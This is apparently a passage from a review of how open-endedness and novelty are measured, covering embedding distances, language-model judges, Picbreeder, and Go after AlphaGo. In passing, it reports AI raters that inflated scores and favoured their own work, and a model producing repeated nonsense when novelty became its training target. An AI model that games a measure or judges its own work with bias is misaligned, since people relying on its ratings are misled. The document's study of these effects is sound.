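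Another limitation is that all the distances in Kong and colleagues' main experiment come from one embedding model. To check the distances, they had two other language models rate how similar 200 pairs of stretches were in meaning, without seeing the distances. The correlations between distance and rated similarity were −0.86 and −0.72, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with a lower rating. The distances therefore capture differences that other language models also detect, but there may be other differences that all three models miss.

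Even with a perfect embedding model, a fixed threshold allows only finitely many novelty events, whoever is talking. Reddit threads would eventually run out of novelty too, so a useful experiment would measure how soon this happens.

### Language models as judges

A program can use a language model, rather than a calculated distance, to judge whether a token is new. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this while a process is running. One language model generates a task for a simulated robot and writes the code for it. Another call to a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. If it is, the robot tries to learn the task, and the result goes into the archive.

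Showing the judge only the most similar tasks is a sensible way to handle a long archive. An exact copy of an old task would have the same embedding as the original, so the judge would see the original and probably reject the copy, as the difference premise requires. However, the program doesn't guarantee that the judge will reject it.

To measure progress, Faldor and colleagues adapted the count from *Enhanced POET* to include only tasks that a language model rates as interesting. The count rose faster in the full system than in versions without the archive or without the judge. This is partly a result of the design, because the judge selects tasks by the same standard as the count. The full system's tasks also covered more of the embedding space, which is more independent evidence.

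*TerraLingua* keeps the judge outside the process. Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells where agents, each controlled by a language model, look for food, reproduce and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave texts for others to read or change. After a run, a set of programs called the AI Anthropologist analyses the record. A Claude model rates the novelty of each new text from 0 to 5, given all earlier texts and their scores. It does this five times, and the final score is the average.

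The scores depend heavily on what came before. At the first step, "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5. One step later, an offer of cooperation received only a 1. Late texts could also score well, such as "I will not be forgotten", which received a 4 at step 369.

Most texts scored zero. The researchers ran each version of the world five times. The table compares the share of texts that scored above 4.2 with their average complexity, a combined score for features such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

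| Version of the world | Texts scoring above 4.2 | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Plentiful food | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Writing a text costs energy | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Agents cannot see existing texts | 0.12% | 0.60 |

The world with plentiful food produced about five times as much novelty as the standard one. But its texts were simpler, and agents built on earlier texts less often. The longest chain of texts in which each drew on the one before averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the standard world. *TerraLingua* therefore treats the additional novelty as noise and regards the standard world as the better example of open-endedness.

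Run length may explain part of the difference. Populations with plentiful food lasted about 419 steps on average, while those in the standard world lasted about 1,671. A text is more likely to be new when few others exist, so a short run can have a high share of novel texts without being more inventive. Longer runs also have more time to form long chains. The share for a whole run does not show whether novelty continues, which would require checking when the high scores occurred.

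Averaging five scores makes the verdicts more stable, but it can't remove a bias that affects all five. Because the AI Anthropologist is separate from the world, the agents never receive its scores and cannot learn to write whatever scores well. Qwen-7B's repeated nonsense shows what can happen when a measure of novelty becomes a training target.

*TerraLingua* concludes that its standard world supports open-ended cultural evolution, whereas Kong and colleagues conclude that their conversations collapsed. Both systems consist of language models that receive no new information from outside. The conclusions may differ because TerraLingua's world has scarce food, successive generations and texts that remain after their writers die. They may instead differ because of the observers, since *TerraLingua* judged single texts and their ancestry, while Kong and colleagues measured the average meaning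 of long stretches of conversation. Researchers could test whether the observers explain the difference by applying both sets of measures to the same records, as the TerraLingua data and Kong and colleagues' code have been published.

New tokens also need not be useful. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) studied agents that build machine-learning programs and compared their solutions with those of human medal winners on the same tasks. The agents explored more novel kinds of solution than the medal winners but achieved less with them. A language model classified what the agents did next in 92 such cases. They usually kept refining the new approach, which made it less novel without a matching gain in results. They also abandoned approaches with little effect less often (6.5% of cases) than those with a large effect (16.4%), which suggests that they could not tell promising ideas from dead ends.

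### Can a fixed measure recognise a new kind of novelty?

All these observers follow rules that someone wrote before the run. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* that such rules will eventually fail, because an open-ended system outgrows any model that a measure relies on. Suppose a biologist measures novelty in a world of single-celled organisms by recording the shape of each cell. When cells begin to form bodies, the most important change is in how they are arranged, which the measure may not register. Stepney and Hickinbotham conclude that trying to quantify open-endedness "misses the point" and that researchers should focus on the mechanisms behind it.

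Stepney and Hickinbotham illustrate their argument with eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are strings of symbols that act on each other like small programs. Parasites that exploit other molecules appear, and those molecules develop defences. According to Channon and colleagues, Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures of evolutionary activity, then designed others to analyse some of these innovations. To design the later measures, they had to know what the innovations were.

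Hughes and colleagues disagree, and say in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important. Their definition partly answers the objection, because its observer can keep learning as new tokens arrive. But someone still has to decide what the observer sees and which errors matter. If the biologist's observer receives only the shapes of single cells, it can keep learning forever without detecting that the cells have formed bodies.

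Language models are another possible answer, and *TerraLingua* recommends them because they can describe novelty in words instead of along a few dimensions chosen in advance. This makes them more flexible than a distance or a count. But a language model that no longer learns is also a fixed observer. Its concepts come from its training data, so it may miss a kind of novelty that people have no words for yet.

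Other researchers want to improve the measures. Channon (2024), in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, combines five methods of analysis to test for continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity, so a system that outgrows one measure might still register on another. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* describes the activity statistics as the best test available but suggests refining them to show what type of evolution is occurring.

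Even researchers who accept the objection seem unable to avoid measures, because showing that a mechanism produces novelty requires a way to recognise it. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, agree that open-ended behaviour will escape any predefined measure, so they study a mechanism instead. They work with Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, and favour patterns that are stable, distinctive and unlike those already found. To show that this helps, they measure the variety of the resulting patterns and report an increase of 0.91% over a simpler method. They also plan to apply the activity statistics in future work.

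How strong the objection is depends on how open-endedness is defined. If an open-ended system must keep outgrowing its observers' models, as Banzhaf and colleagues hold, it will outgrow any measure based on one fixed model. Under Sigaud and colleagues' definition, an open-ended system need not outgrow such a measure. For example, a counter is open-ended for the exact-match observer, whose single rule works for every number the counter produces.

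The objection casts doubt on negative results but not on positive ones. If a fixed observer keeps finding novelty, that result stands, whatever else the observer may have missed. But if it stops finding novelty, the process may have moved on to something the observer cannot recognise. Kong and colleagues' curves level off, so they are open to this doubt in principle, although the researchers also read some of the transcripts and found nonsense in the most extreme conditions.

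Revising a measure in response to a system's behaviour brings back the risk of choosing an observer to fit the tokens. Researchers can reduce this risk by designing the new measure on one set of runs and testing it on another. For instance, if Stringmol's molecules develop an unexpected defence in one run, a researcher can write a program that recognises defences of that type, then use it unchanged to count them in runs that nobody has examined.

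## People as observers

A person looking at an unfamiliar picture may notice something that no programmer thought to measure. People also decide whether a new machine, theory or work of art is useful to them. Researchers still disagree about whether human observers should take priority over all others.

### The case for human observers

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues call people the "pre-eminent" observers for AI research, because researchers want to produce things that are valuable to individuals and society. Human interests also give a search some direction. A system that looked for novelty among all possible proteins or theorems could spend forever on useless or obscure ones. Safety is another reason to use human observers, because people can oversee a system only if they understand what it produces. A system with a better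 memory than theirs might keep finding its own output novel and learnable after people could no longer follow it.

Of these arguments, only the one about search depends on people's sense of what is new. A new alloy can be useful to people who cannot tell it from an old one. For safety, people need to be able to learn from the output, but an overseer might prefer a system that never surprised anyone. For search, a program could supply some of the judgment about novelty. Hughes and colleagues suggest putting a "proxy observer" inside the system, such as a language model that estimates what people would find novel and interesting.

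Their definition still admits any observer, so it can cover evolution, which produced new species for billions of years before people existed. Researchers may also want to apply it to a superhuman system whose novelties people cannot follow. The claim that no observer would find television static open-ended also makes sense only if the definition covers all observers. A laboratory can accept this definition and still choose people as the observers for its own products.

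People can sometimes keep using a novelty that they would not have found themselves. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three learning programs joined the first generation of participants. The programs introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people discovered alone. It spread and persisted through four later generations of only people.

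### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, let people steer the evolution of pictures. Secretan, Beato and colleagues argue in *Picbreeder* that human selection is a natural approach when quality is subjective or hard to define formally. A neural network generated each picture. A visitor saw 15 pictures and selected the ones they liked, and the program bred the next generation from those (*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, 2012). Visitors could publish their results, and others could continue from there. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures after seven years.

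Most pictures that such networks can generate are meaningless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull and a butterfly. Woolley and Stanley later ran an automated search with the same algorithm, using pictures like these as explicit targets, and it failed to find them again. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the site's success partly to the lack of a fixed goal, which meant that a visitor could start breeding teapots if an egg began to look like one.

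*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* also describes Picbreeder as generating novel images "indefinitely", but no record of the site could show this. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Picbreeder closed around 2016, and the surviving data cover 9,758 published pictures, or about three a day. The number of novelty events is also uncertain, because visitors selected pictures they liked, which may not have been new to them.

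A fall in activity would not show that novelty had run out either, because people who judge pictures get tired after a few generations, as *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) notes. Picbreeder reduced this problem by dividing the work among its users, and *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) reports that many different users often contributed to a long line of descent. But the site therefore had over a thousand observers with separate memories instead of one who had seen everything, so a picture could be new to one user and familiar to another.

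Programs can replace tired visitors, but they also have limited memory. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which can interpret both pictures and text, breed the pictures. Before choosing a starting point, a model is given 100 published pictures, including highly rated, popular, recent and random ones. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier sessions, rates pictures from 1 to 5. It can recognise a repeated picture only if its sample also includes the original.

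People may recognise novelty and still steer a process away from it. Youngblood and colleagues analysed 130,882 lines of descent on Artbreeder, a later site inspired by Picbreeder where users remix each other's images. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, even though the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. Over time the images drifted towards common themes, partly because of the users' choices and partly because the image generator made some images easier to reach than others.

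### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. One of its most famous moves, Move 37, was a type of move that professionals considered bad. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) cites an estimate that a human professional would have played it about one time in ten thousand. Within months, professionals were experimenting with similar moves.

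Hughes and colleagues regard AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts. They treat its strategies at successive stages of training as tokens. These were novel because they included winning moves that professionals would rarely have played, and learnable because people could improve by studying them. An average player would find the strategies novel at an earlier stage, but the play would eventually become too unusual for them to learn anything from it.

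*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) is cited to show that people can learn to win more often against AlphaGo, but it supports a weaker claim, because it covers games that professionals played against each other. Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They measured novelty by finding the move at which a game first differed from every earlier game in their data. For example, if an earlier game had begun with the same nine moves but none with the same ten, the game became new at move 10.

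Such departures tend to come later in a game as the record grows, because more openings are already in it. After superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017, they suddenly came earlier. The new moves also got better. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman program, to measure how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's preferred move. Before 2016, the moves that made a game new lowered it by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

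Copying does not fully explain these changes. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but novelty and quality both rose even when Shin and colleagues excluded such moves. The trend in novelty also hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if those games had been played just before AlphaGo's victory. The study had no comparison group of players without access to the programs, so it can't establish that the programs caused the whole improvement.

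It also provides little evidence about whether novelty will last. The database acts as an observer that recognizes only exact matches of opening sequences, and 99% of games were already new to it by move 21. Almost every game therefore contains a novelty event for this observer, with or without AlphaGo, and only the timing of that event changed.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves played in a corner of the board in nearly 70,000 games of Go from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before the public gained access to a strong program in 2017, but it soon made up 18.7% of the total. The share of the four most popular patterns rose from between 8% and 13% to 37%. A broader measure of concentration rose about tenfold, equivalent to players going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

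Youngblood and colleagues distinguish novelty from diversity, which reconciles these results. Novelty depends on how far an item departs from what came before, and diversity on how much the items in a set differ from one another. When one player tries a new pattern and everyone else adopts it, the exact-match observer sees one novelty event, and diversity then falls.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change then returned to its level before AlphaGo. Two moves are a very coarse token, however. There are only 16,902 possible pairs, ignoring rotations and reflections of the board, and players have used 256 of them. An observer who sees only these moves could miss a lot of novelty later in the game.

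Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, estimated how strongly the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens in others, using the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo. It had begun to rise around 2008, when earlier programs were improving, so AlphaGo can't have started the trend. The studies are consistent with a few years of rapid change followed by a stable new style among professionals.

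Go couldn't provide endless novelty in the strict sense anyway. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, a number with 173 digits. An observer who satisfies the difference premise and counts positions as tokens would eventually run out of new ones.

### Ideas that are new one at a time

A source can produce novel research ideas without producing many different ones. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research ideas from people and from a language model, and judged the model's ideas to be more novel on average. But the model had generated several thousand ideas, and most of them were duplicates. The ratings are good evidence about the ideas the experts saw, but we can't tell from a high rating for one idea how soon the model will start repeating itself.

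People who rely on the same model can also end up with the same ideas. Youngblood and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. All the ideas from participants who worked without ChatGPT were unique, whereas 94% of the ideas from those who used it shared concepts with others. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Each of them may have thought the name was new, but an observer who saw all the answers would have counted only one new name.

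### How far judges agree

People often disagree about novelty, even when they are experts. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected reviews of 6,410 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. About three experts had reviewed each paper, scoring its technical and empirical novelty separately. The researchers removed every paper for which any of these scores differed by more than one point, which eliminated 45% of the papers and left 3,535. This 45% overestimates disagreement between people, because a single reviewer may give different scores to a paper that combines a new method with unsurprising results.

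A claim that a process is open-ended "for people" needs a rule for combining their judgments of what is new. One rule is to count a token as new if at least one member of a fixed, finite panel calls it new. Under this rule, if novelty events never end for the panel, they never end for at least one member, because if they ended for every member, they would end for the panel too. Another rule is to require unanimity. In that case, if one member finds only the odd-numbered tokens new and another only the even-numbered ones, the panel never has a novelty event, even though the process may be open-ended for both members.

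After further checks, Schopf and Färber had 1,381 ideas on which people largely agreed. They converted the reviewers' scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They then gave language models a summary of each idea and the titles and abstracts of related papers, and asked for a score on the same scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the test with newer models.

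The table shows the results for the 277 test ideas. Macro-F1 measures how accurately a judge identifies the ideas with each score, averaged over the five scores. A perfect judge gets 100. The two rows for guessing are calculated from the number of test ideas with each score.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Pick a score at random | 18.5 | 1.44 |
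| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 0.8 |

A judge who always answered 3 would have a smaller average error than GPT-5, although Schopf and Färber find the models' small average errors somewhat reassuring. The models' scores were mostly 3 or 4, and none of the models in the first study correctly identified an idea with a score of 1. Yet their output included many of the same arguments as the reviewers gave. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they were given only summaries, while the reviewers had the full papers.

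Schopf and colleagues argue that the models form better judgments while reasoning than they express in their final scores. They trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' scores from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. On average, this raised macro-F1 by 22.3% over the best rival method, and the highest macro-F1 was 25.2. Some of the gain may come from learning how often reviewers give each score, since random guesses that matched those frequencies would reach about 20. But fine-tuned models had learned from the same human scores and did worse, so the internal activity probably contains useful information. Neither study covers the stronger models released later in 2026.

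A judge may not need to match human scores to guide a process usefully. Youngblood and colleagues describe a collaborative programming experiment in which AI raters gave inflated scores and favoured their own work. Letting an AI instead of a person choose which version to continue from still did no harm, as long as a person wrote the instructions.

### The reader who forgets

Human memory also limits what people can judge. Hughes and colleagues imagine a reader who works through harder and harder Wikipedia articles and eventually begins to forget the earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow, so the series stops being learnable.

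Under the definition by Sigaud and colleagues, forgetting can create open-endedness, rather than destroy it as it can under the other definition. Someone who keeps rereading the same articles, and has always forgotten each one by the time it comes round again, violates the difference premise, like the forgetful observer of the A, B, C cycle.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a reader with a perfect memory would find nothing new in a narrow field, such as elliptic-curve cryptography, after understanding every article on it. People keep making discoveries in such fields by experimenting and reasoning, which a fixed collection of articles can't replace.

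Written records help a group avoid mistaking old things for new. In Beheim's data, a Go opening with the first two stones in diagonally opposite corners disappeared during Japan's Edo period, which ended in 1868, and returned in the late twentieth century. A player who knew only recent games might have thought it was new, but the database shows it was a revival. But the moves that followed were different, so an observer who judged longer sequences could still have found novelty in the revived games.

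Records help people recognize repetition only if they survive and somebody consults them. Few early Go players left games that still exist, so a move missing from the database may have been played before. In science, Schopf and Färber note that the literature is growing too fast for people to check every idea by hand, and that automated judges sometimes class well-established ideas as novel. A research group can therefore violate the difference premise even when the earlier work is in its library.

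Storing knowledge does not make it learnable. A library can preserve the definition of a derivative, but people still have to learn it before it helps them with the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues argue that human technology stays open-ended for people only because they can compress knowledge enough for their collective memory to hold it. A textbook that replaces a hundred papers compresses knowledge in this way, and a student can learn from it in a year what took researchers decades to work out.

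Even a well-organised group has finite memory if its storage is fixed, so the limit on what a finite observer can recognise applies to it too. To escape that limit, the group would have to keep expanding its archive forever, and later generations would have to keep using it. Studies can show what people found new during a few weeks of an experiment, eight years of a website or four centuries of a game, but not that there will always be something new for later generations.
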